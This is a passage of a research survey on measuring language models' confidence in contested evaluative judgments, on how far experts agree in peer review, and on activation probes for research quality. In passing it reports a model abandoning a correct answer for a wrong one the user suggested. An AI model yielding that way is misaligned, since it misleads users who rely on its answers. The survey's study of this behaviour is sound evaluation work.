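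The survey also separated entropy within each wording of a question from entropy caused by differences between wordings. Suppose a model always answers "promising" when that option comes first and never when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the share of "promising" answers is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, but within each order the entropy is 0. The model's answer depends on the option order and not on the case for debate, so a researcher should compute the entropy separately for each wording before interpreting the total.

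Sauter and Schirmer drew their dilemmas from the same ambiguous set, and newer models from most companies kept to the moral rule more firmly than older ones, in many cases choosing to break it less than a quarter of the time. The dilemmas hadn't become any clearer since 2023, so the difference came from changes in the models. A verdict on debate could likewise go from 0.7 to 0.95 between two versions of a model without any new evidence about debate.

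### How far the model matches the spread of human verdicts

Now suppose ten alignment researchers vote on whether debate is promising and split 5 to 5. Their share is 0.5, which differs from the model's share by |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) measured this kind of gap on 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as there were human ones, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. The shares were close when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly split, the average gap was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of different models. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

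Sauter and Schirmer's small human survey also shows a modest match between models and people. They sorted the choices of both into "break the rule", "keep the rule" and "ambiguous" (a share between 0.4 and 0.6). The six models they highlight fell into the same category as people on 35% to 65% of the 20 dilemmas.

A gap of 0.4 is an error only if the model's share is supposed to represent expert opinion. If there is a fact about whether debate is promising, the model's answers may match those of the five researchers who are right. But a funder who reads 18 favourable answers out of 20 as a sign of consensus would be wrong about the field, even if debate is promising.

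The same 5 to 5 vote could also come from five researchers who are convinced and five who are opposed, or from ten who are undecided and picked a side because the form required it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), on dilemmas about allocating organs, stresses that people often hesitate when the considerations are closely balanced. Models given an explicit way to express indecision used it far less often than people did. A survey of experts should therefore offer "I can't tell" as an answer and record it separately from the votes for and against.

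Asking about each part of a judgment separately can show where people disagree. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.92 on which action was best for the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable overall. (Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) Experts might similarly agree about who would benefit from work on debate but disagree about whether to fund it. Their 0.5 would then be weak evidence about debate's technical prospects.

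Researchers have had limited success in adjusting models to reproduce such a spread. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) had models rate how people would experience emotional events and compared their ratings with those of human annotators. The models captured the average rating better than the variation between people. The researchers also tried two methods of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts confidence scores after training, but these often gave unsatisfactory results. This isn't very surprising, since such methods are designed to put the right probability on a correct answer, and the task had a distribution of ratings instead.

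Adding personality traits and demographic details to the prompt helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance from the human distribution fell from 1.078 to 0.958. But Russo and colleagues found that prompting with age and gender did slightly worse than ordinary prompting with the best models, while prompting with the values people cite on each topic improved the match considerably. For debate, a researcher might prompt a model to answer as ten alignment researchers with different priorities. The spread of answers would depend heavily on the priorities the researcher chose, unless those priorities came from a survey.

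### The probability of a stated outcome

Calibration becomes possible again if the researcher replaces "promising" with an observable outcome. In the running example, the outcome would be that debate works in tests and also scales to much more capable models, which has a 0.18 chance. The statement would have to specify the tests, how much more capable the models must be, how large the judges' advantage must be and the deadline. Without those details, scorers would argue about the meaning of "scales" as they would have about "promising".

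A single forecast of 0.18 can't be right or wrong by itself. If a model gave that probability to 50 independent outcomes, about 9 should happen, and anything from 4 to 14 would be unremarkable. Testing the model's forecasts therefore requires many whose outcomes are known, which may take years for research forecasts.

Laboratories mostly run large experiments on approaches that already look good, so the forecasts that get checked aren't a random sample. A model could be well calibrated on the approaches that received funding and far too optimistic about the others. One remedy is to fund a few approaches chosen at random from the middle of the ranking. Another is to forecast the results of experiments small enough to run on every approach.

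A probe trained to predict these outcomes would have a definite target. It would also have the same transfer problem as correctness probes, because its training labels would have to come from questions whose outcomes are already known, which are older and probably easier.

### Comparing a stated 80% with each number

Suppose the model tells a user that it is 80% sure debate is promising. Whether it is overconfident depends on the comparison:

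| Quantity | Value | How a stated 80% compares | What could change this number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's own answers saying "promising" | 0.9 | a little low | a different sampling temperature |
| Share of the expert panel saying "promising" | 0.5 | too high | a different panel |
| Chance of working in tests and scaling | 0.18 | far too high | a stricter definition of "scales" |

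All three numbers could be accurate at once, because 0.18 is above a threshold of 0.15 but below one of 0.25. If the model usually applied the lower threshold and accounted for half the panel using the higher one, it would answer "promising" most of the time and correctly predict an even split. None of the three alone is the model's confidence, and their average, about 0.53, doesn't measure anything.

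The samples are also small. With 18 favourable answers out of 20, the model's underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.70 and 0.97, and with 5 out of 10, the wider field's share could be between 0.24 and 0.76. More sampling would narrow both ranges but wouldn't make the two shares converge.

Measures of confidence can move in opposite directions even on questions with known answers. *Not One Belief* tracked four measures while a user kept talking to a model about factual questions: the confidence the model stated, the likelihood it gave to its own answer, the probability it gave when asked whether its answer was true, and a frozen probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed flat or rose. Likelihood often rose on the same turns. The self-assessed probability hardly moved, except when the user suggested a wrong answer and the model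 abandoned a correct one for it. In those cases it fell by 0.85 on average. The frozen probe followed whichever answer the model kept, but this pattern didn't hold on new questions in four of the other models.

With factual questions, researchers can find out which of these measures to trust by looking up the answers. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this for 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Confidence stated alongside the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes, so these figures are rough, but they show that agreement between samples isn't automatically a better guide than stated confidence.

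The study started with 100 questions and dropped one, on the origin of French fries, because the answer was disputed. Its stated limits also exclude subjective advice, creative writing and claims whose truth changes over time. "Debate is promising" is disputed, partly subjective and likely to change with the next experiment, so the study doesn't show how far to trust a stated 80% confidence in it.

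Putting the confidence into words doesn't help much. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of new samples that didn't contradict it, then averaged this for each hedging phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one set of questions differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 when they came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from other sets. So "probably" in "debate is probably promising" may not indicate the same confidence as "probably" in an answer about geography.

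### Stability as a check on overstated certainty

Someone could accept all this and still argue that stability helps catch exaggeration. Suppose a model says it is 95% sure that debate is promising. When the researcher asks again in 20 new conversations, the model gives the same answer in 11 and says it is 95% sure that debate isn't promising in the other 9. These can't all be probabilities of the same claim. Either the model is overstating its certainty or it means different things by "promising" in different conversations, and either way the researcher shouldn't rely on the 95%. This check doesn't require an answer key or a position on whether evaluative claims can be true.

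Repeated sampling can count against a model's stated 95% confidence but can't justify it, because a verdict can stay the same for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight. *Not One Belief* followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after the user asked once more. Asking again fixed two of them, starting a new chat fixed none, and supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%.

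When the same model could abstain, it did so on 94% of these wrong answers, but also on 62% of the correct answers it had kept. So it had persisted partly because it had to answer. A researcher checking the verdict on debate should include an option to abstain, though the models in the kidney study rarely admitted indecision even when they could.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) fits a logistic regression to an entropy score and a correctness probe's score, since the probe may catch errors that the model makes consistently. But both the probe and the regression need marked answers for training, so this method isn't available for claims about what is promising.

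Even for a perfectly rational model, the share of samples that give an answer would be a misleading measure of confidence in it. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 60% will answer "yes" every time someone asks whether rain is more likely than not. Similarly, a model that considers debate slightly more likely than not to meet its standard could say "promising" 20 times out of 20. The entropy of its answers would be 0, but a user would be wrong to read that as certainty.

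Unstable verdicts can mislead too. Suppose all 20 answers include a forecast, and every forecast puts debate's chance of success between 0.17 and 0.19. In half of the conversations the model uses a bar of 0.15 for "promising", and in the other half 0.25, so the verdicts split 10 to 10. The entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit, even though the model's forecasts barely differ. If the researcher fixes the bar at 0.15 in the prompt and asks again, the verdicts should all be "promising". If they still split, the model is probably unsure about debate itself, or isn't using its forecast to reach its verdict.

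## How far researchers agree on which work is promising

A probe for "promising" would have to learn from labels, and experts are the obvious source. If experts disagree, the labels depend on which experts gave them. Machine learning has unusually good evidence about how much experts disagree, because NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers.

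### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two independent committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that both finished reviewing, or 26%. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on about 38%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

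*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with 35% for random decisions. This makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were, because the total includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers, compared with 39% for random decisions. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

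The two committees agreed least on which papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights". One picked 29 and the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about 1 expected by chance. This is a problem for a probe, since calling an approach promising is more like picking a highlight than checking that a paper is sound.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the 2014 submissions' citation counts seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference might come from selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to shrink a correlation.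 Citations measure popularity as well as merit.

Reviewers had also rated their confidence in their own reviews, and for accepted papers these ratings predicted citations better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, even a human's stated confidence can be useful evidence of something other than whether the verdict is right, in this case how clearly the paper is written.

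### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement between reviewers limits how well any probe can appear to do. Suppose a reviewer's score for a paper is

y = f + e

where f is the average view of all possible reviewers and e is this reviewer's departure from it. Choose the scale so that y has a variance of 1. If two reviewers' departures are unrelated, their scores have only f in common, so the correlation r between them equals the variance of f. Now imagine a perfect predictor of the average view, which outputs f for every paper. Its correlation with a single reviewer is

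cov(f, y) / (√var(f) × √var(y)) = r / (√r × 1) = √r

If r is 0.25, the perfect predictor reaches only 0.5. Averaging k reviewers shrinks the variance of the departures to (1 − r)/k and leaves f alone. The reliability of the average, meaning its correlation with the average of another k reviewers, is then

r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

For four reviewers this is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1875) = 0.57, and the ceiling is √0.57, or about 0.76.

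| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Best possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

An r of 0.25 is realistic for conference papers. In 2021 the two committees' average first scores correlated at 0.575, and nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Solving the formula for r gives 0.25 if each committee gave a paper four reviews and 0.31 if it gave three.

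Cortes and Lawrence estimate a higher r, about 0.50. They fitted a model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014, splitting each score into a part common to all reviewers, the reviewer's usual strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Their estimate of r follows from the nearly equal variances of the common part and the personal opinion, 1.28 and 1.27. They consider it consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but that correlation is between averages, and if r were 0.50, averages of three reviewers should have correlated at about 0.75. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, making their scores more similar to each other's than to an outsider's. The lower estimate of r seems safer.

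A probe that correlated at 0.45 with individual reviewers might therefore be close to the best possible, even if it looks weak. A correlation of 0.8 would be suspicious, and the researcher should check whether the probe had access to information about the reviewers. The ceiling affects testing more than training. With thousands of papers, a probe can learn the average view from one review each, because individual reviewers' departures from that average tend to cancel out. Testing it properly requires several reviewers per paper, or at least an estimate of r.

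The ceiling also concerns the reviewers' average view, which may be wrong. If reviewers as a group overrate fashionable topics, f includes that error and a perfect predictor of f reproduces it. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting references, and so agree completely but make worthless choices.

### Ideas that nobody has tried

Conference reviewers can see a paper's results, but someone who calls debate promising is judging work that researchers haven't done yet. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied judgments of this kind in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They collected ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers wrote 49, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed) generated 49, and one of the study's researchers picked another 49 by hand from the system's output.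 Without knowing the source of each idea, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 papers and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR, another large conference, in 2024. Each idea had only two to four reviewers, so a "half" was often one person, which lowers the figure. But the comparison covered only the ideas rated best and worst, on which agreement should be easiest.

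The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea and at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. In the earlier example, this would mean giving a lot of weight to how valuable debate would be if it worked and very little to whether anyone could carry out the project.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

The follow-up is a rare case in which judgments of promise could be compared with how the projects turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. People had come up with 19 of the ideas, and the AI system had generated the other 24. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset but not the proposed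 method. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas, but their scores fell further and they finished behind. Both the initial lead and the difference in decline were statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead wasn't significant when each idea counted once (p = 0.18 for the overall score). It became significant when Si and colleagues counted each review separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first test is better. It is safest to conclude only that the AI ideas lost their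 advantage.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean. The AI ideas in this study had an average overall score of 5.38 before execution, while the system's 49 top-ranked ideas in the earlier study averaged 4.83. If the executed ideas scored higher partly because they drew generous reviewers, their scores would have dropped even if reviewers had only reread the proposals. But this could account for at most 0.55 points of the 1.98-point fall. The fall may also be partly due to six projects, all based on AI ideas, in which the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one. The human evaluation had impressed some reviewers, but leaving these projects out didn't change the result.

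The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before execution, many of them assumed the experiments would succeed when they judged the ideas. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the result was hard to predict. After execution, nearly all of them considered how well the method had performed. A probe trained on the pre-execution scores would therefore learn something like how valuable an idea would be if it worked. For debate, that value could be very high even though the chance of success is 0.18.

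Average scores for the two groups are little evidence of whether reviewers could pick out individual winners. Si and colleagues also correlated each idea's overall score before execution with its score afterwards. The correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. Unreliable scores pull these correlations toward zero. Suppose the average score had a reliability of 0.4 before execution and 0.6 afterwards. These values are invented but plausible, and with them a perfect match between the underlying average views would produce a correlation of only √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. With about 20 ideas in each group, a moderate link is also still possible. But the results give no positive reason to think that these experts' early scores would make good labels for later success.

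The outcome here was also an expert judgment, although of actual results. The ideas were small prompting projects, whereas a research programme on debate would take years. Reviewers might be better or worse at judging a broad direction than a particular trick.

In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) made 26 pairs, each matching an idea as its authors carried it out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge look up literature didn't prevent this. Untested ideas have an advantage because nobody has yet had to complicate them to account for awkward results.

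### Ratings of AI safety research areas

Expert opinion about AI safety usually concerns whole research areas rather than single papers. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of AI reliability and security research and defines "promise" as importance multiplied by tractability. Both factors refer to how far an area could reduce severe harms with $10 million of funding.

Defining importance as a reduction in severe harms removes some of the ambiguity. Part of the dispute between researchers A and B is then about how much harm a few years of better supervision would prevent, though they could still disagree about which harms count as severe.

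Multiplying importance by tractability can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert gives debate 4 for importance and 2 for tractability, while another gives it 2 and 4. Both get a promise score of 8, for opposite reasons. Averaging their ratings before multiplying gives 3 × 3 = 9, higher than either expert's score. A probe trained on the product couldn't distinguish an important problem that is hard to work on from a minor one that is easy. Anyone using such labels would want each rating separately, along with its spread across experts.

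Which areas count as promising on this definition also depends on the budget. An area that can't make much progress with $10 million might make a lot with $500 million, and the survey's researchers list important but less tractable areas separately for funders with more money or more patience.

### Votes between rival proposals

Experts may find it easier to compare two proposals than to score one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 such comparisons from 105 computer scientists for *Ideation Arena*. Fourteen language models and ten versions of research agents wrote proposals after reading the titles and abstracts of the same background papers. Experts saw two proposals at a time without knowing which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would rather invest time and resources in, which is close to what a funder means by "promising".

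Experts who judged the same pair agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Small pilots in biology and physics gave about 54%. The ranking of the systems was still very stable, because each system took part in roughly 430 to 640 comparisons and individual disagreements largely cancelled out. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half of the experts, the new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full one. This stability doesn't show that anyone can reliably rank two particular ideas.

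When two systems had similar ratings, experts preferred the overall quality of the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a longer proposal can include more technical detail, and the effect was strongest when experts judged how specific the proposals were (58.7%). But the system rankings changed noticeably when Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 between the adjusted and original rankings. A probe trained on these votes could score well partly by detecting length, which researchers could check by testing it on pairs of equal length.

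Chen and colleagues also measured how well 14 language models could predict the votes. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched experts on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and the others matched them between 59.5% and 68.8% of the time. Feasibility was the hardest of the five qualities to predict, with the best model reaching only 64.6%.

Gemini's top score of 72.6% is oddly high, because disagreement among experts limits how often any judge can match a single expert's vote. If a share p of experts prefers one proposal in a pair, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.568 gives p = 0.684, so a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single expert about 68% of the time. The limit is lower if p varies between pairs.

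The 56.8% agreement figure may be too low, or the pairs that several experts judged may have been harder than the rest. The published reliability figures also conflict. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's α of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When two answers are equally common, that corresponds to about 80% agreement, which would put the ceiling near 89%. Until somebody reconciles the two figures, we can't tell whether the best AI judge is close to the ceiling or far below it.

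### Noise or different values

Experts may disagree for either of two reasons, which have very different consequences for a probe. They may be making errors about a fact, as people do when they estimate the number of beans in a jar, in which case averaging more reviewers gets closer to the right answer. Or they may want different things from research, in which case it may be that none of them is mistaken, and adding reviewers won't remove the disagreement. For example, if half of the experts would rate debate 9 and half would rate it 3, the average is 6, a score that none of them would give.

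There were both borderline papers and real disagreements in the 2021 experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the senior committee members responsible for the 203 papers on which the two committees reached different decisions, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the responses, the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent still stood by their own committee's decision, and only 7% thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes had a factual cause, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee noticed. In others, expert reviewers disagreed about how valuable the contribution was.

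In a parallel survey, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. This suggests that they differ in values or taste. Missing information is a less likely explanation because co-authors usually know their papers far better than a reviewer does, although they can still misjudge how the field will respond.

A researcher could separate lasting differences of opinion from noise by asking reviewers to score the same ideas again some months later, once they have forgotten their first scores. Suppose two different reviewers' scores correlate at 0.25, and each reviewer's scores correlate at 0.60 with their own earlier ones. Then 25% of the variance is shared by all reviewers, 35% is a lasting personal view, and 40% is noise. A probe that predicted the shared view could correlate at most 0.5 with a single reviewer's scores,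 while one fitted to that reviewer could reach √0.60, or about 0.77. With enough labels from each expert, it might therefore be better to build a probe for each one than a single probe for the whole field.

The part of a reviewer's judgment that is personal and stable over time may reflect knowledge as well as values. For example, one reviewer may know of an old paper that makes an idea look less original, and will still remember it months later. To test for this, the researcher could give all the reviewers the same background evidence and ask for their forecasts before their verdicts. If the forecasts converged but the verdicts didn't, the remaining disagreement would probably be about values or the threshold for calling something promising.

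Cortes and Lawrence propose a related reform for conferences, in which reviewers would score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and the committee would agree on how to weight them. A panel judging debate could apply the same idea by recording each expert's forecast, values and bar for "promising" alongside their vote. A researcher could then train a probe on the forecasts alone.

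## Experiments with probes for research quality

Conference reviews show how much experts disagree, but they can also supply labels for a probe. In *Good Idea or Not, Representation of LLM Could Tell* (2024), Xu, Xue and colleagues used reviewers' scores as labels. Other researchers have used citations or people's choices between two texts.

### Reviewers' scores

Xu and colleagues collected 3,795 submissions to the 2023 ICLR conference, ran each abstract through LLaMA-2-7B (a 2023 Meta model), and recorded the activations at the last token. They then trained a small network to predict the reviewers' average overall score from these activations. The network has a hidden layer, so it isn't a linear probe, but as with a linear probe, training it leaves the language model unchanged.

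They sorted the papers by how much the reviewers' scores varied, trained on the 5% or 30% with the least variation, and tested on the rest. This table gives Spearman correlations with the reviewers, which compare the order of two sets of scores and equal 1 when the order is the same:

| Source of the score | Trained on 5% | Trained on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Network on LLaMA-2's activations | 0.28 | 0.34 |
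| Network on the activations of SciBERT, a smaller model trained on scientific text | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-2 fine-tuned to write a score | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 asked for a score | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| One reviewer, compared with the paper's other reviewers | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The activations predicted the scores much better than the model's written answers did. Xu and colleagues also point out that the network slightly outperformed the human reviewer when it trained on 30% of the papers, but that comparison favors the network. Moving the uncontroversial papers into the training set left the controversial ones for testing, which is probably why the human reviewer's figure fell from 0.42 to 0.33. A single reviewer's score is also noisy, so a network that had learned the average view should beat any one reviewer.

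The published figures are for the best layer in each test. That layer varied, so choosing one in advance would probably give slightly lower correlations. Abstracts also usually report results, so the tests mostly covered finished work.

### Citations and journal rankings

A probe's weights alone don't show what its direction represents. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the concepts in a model's activations that go with high-quality research. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features while keeping nearly all of them at 0 for any given token. For example, an autoencoder might rebuild the activations for a word in a medical paper as 4 times a "clinical trial" feature plus 2 times a "mobile phone" feature. Because so few features are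 active at once, people can often work out what each represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The researchers had Google's Gemma 2 write a three-sentence summary of each of 38,639 computer science papers, then averaged about 16,000 features over the words of each summary. They did this with a 2-billion-parameter model and at two layers of a 9-billion-parameter model.

They had no direct measure of quality, so they used three stand-ins: the number of citations a paper received in five years, its journal's SJR value, and its journal's h-index. SJR counts citations to the journal, giving more weight to those from prestigious journals. The h-index is the largest number h such that the journal has published h articles with at least h citations each. For each measure, they kept only the papers in the top and bottom quarters, so guessing would be right half the time. They then fitted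 a decision tree, which classifies a paper through a series of yes–no questions, such as whether its "survey" feature is above a certain level.

| Stand-in for quality | Accuracy of the trees in the three set-ups | Accuracy of BERT trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 67%, 72%, 65% | 65% |
| Journal's SJR value | 76%, 75%, 73% | 81% |
| Journal's h-index | 71%, 74%, 75% | 83% |

The trees predicted all three measures fairly well, but BERT, the 2018 Google model, did better on both journal measures. McCoubrey and colleagues weren't aiming for the highest accuracy. They wanted to see which features the trees relied on, and they sorted these into four kinds:

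- research methods, such as randomised trials and qualitative studies
- type of publication, especially surveys and literature reviews, which tend to receive more citations
- fields and technologies, such as cloud computing, mobile phone standards and electricity grids
- academic language and specialised jargon

McCoubrey and colleagues conclude that the models encode scientific quality along several dimensions. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the tree connected the features to quality. A tree fitted to any other label, such as the country a paper came from, would also pick out features that correlate with it. The results do show that Gemma's activations represent whether a paper is a survey and which field it belongs to, but not that Gemma uses either as evidence of the paper's quality.

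Most of these features also look more like signs of quality than quality itself. Some features about methods may be an exception, since a randomised trial often does give better evidence. But surveys attract citations partly because they are convenient to cite, and McCoubrey and colleagues link the citation features to how easily other researchers can find a paper. Some trees used features for contact information. A citation probe applied to work on debate could rank a survey of the topic above the experiment that first showed whether debate works.

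The journal measures have another problem, because every paper in a journal gets the same label. The researchers split the papers 70:30 for training and testing, and they don't mention keeping each journal's papers on one side of the split. A tree could therefore do well by learning that papers on, say, wireless networks usually come from highly ranked journals.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage research update posted on LessWrong, also used citations, but to test models' research taste from their answers. Near-frontier models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for taste, so this result may be weak evidence about the models' judgment.

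### Probes in place of AI judges

Developers often ask one language model to judge text that another has written. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tested whether a probe on the judge's activations agrees with people better than the judge's own answer does. Their prompt shows two texts and ends with a sentence such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1". They ran it once with "1" and once with "2", recorded the activations at that last token, and subtracted the average for each ending, as in contrast-consistent search. If x₁ and x₂ are the resulting activations, the probe's estimate that Choice 1 is better is

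p = sigmoid(w·(x₁ − x₂))

They found w either by logistic regression on human labels or, without labels, by taking the main direction along which the differences vary.

The experiments covered models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, and six datasets, three on the quality of summaries and stories and three on common sense. The label-free probes agreed with the human labels better than the models' answers did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples usually did better still, and in the Gemma models they also beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that small models with weak written answers carry rich evaluative signals in their activations.

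The label-free probes transferred well between datasets in Llama-3.1-70B. On one set of news summaries, they had an F1 score of 0.77 whichever of the other five datasets they were built from. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Probes trained with labels scored between 0.63 and 0.78 on the same test. Maiya and colleagues think the label-free method finds a general feature of belief or judgment.

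That feature may be whether the model agrees with the prompt, which asserts that one choice is better. Agreement could be the main difference between the prompt's two versions. This would explain why one direction works for both common sense and coherence, and why its F1 scores reached 0.99 on a common-sense dataset, where a large model will nearly always answer correctly. A probe like this could be a good way to find out which of two research proposals a model rates higher, but it would repeat the model's mistakes about them.

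### Why the baseline matters

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well a much simpler rule would do. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows this unusually clearly, because its November version withdraws the results of the first version. The paper uses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which a person chose the better of two chat replies, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token.

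The first version reported that a small network picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time and a linear probe 84.5%. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the original test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin swapped the order, the network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The linear probe had a different problem, which was that each pair appeared in the data twice, as the difference d between the two replies' activations and as −d, and one copy could be in the training set while the other was in the test set. Because w·(−d) = −(w·d), a probe that had learned the right answer for one copy also got the other right.

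An intermediate version then made the linear probe look weaker than it was. It cut off the end of long conversations, which is the only part that differs within a pair. This made the two conversations identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the test counted all 615 as errors.

The probe's corrected accuracy of 61.5% was about 9 percentage points higher than that of simple baselines using reply length and activation norm, or overall size. Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time. Choosing the reply with the larger activation norm was right 52.9% of the time, as was a regression that used both length and norm. These comparisons matter because people might prefer longer replies, and a probe can easily detect length from activations. Kirin adds that the probe could still depend on length in less obvious ways.

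In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) got a similar accuracy of about 60% on the same dataset. They suggest that their probe is close to the ceiling, because human annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of these pairs. But as with the experts' votes on rival proposals, a probe that sides with the majority can score higher than the agreement rate. The ceiling would be about 75% if the majority were the same size on every pair, and as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

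They also studied preferences from a more diverse group of people. Preferred and rejected replies had clearly different average activations in the models without chat training, but the difference was much smaller or absent after chat training. A probe on a chat model might therefore have trouble predicting the judgments of researchers with unusual priorities, even if a probe on the same model before chat training could do it.

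### Models' research taste from outside

A useful baseline for a probe is how well the model chooses between research proposals when asked, although its activations may contain more information than its answers show.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim about debate. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each group of three. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, strongly confident preferences agreed with other researchers' preferences 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels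 on these 92 pairs 77% of the time.

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. The test contains only clear cases, and debate might not be a clear case.

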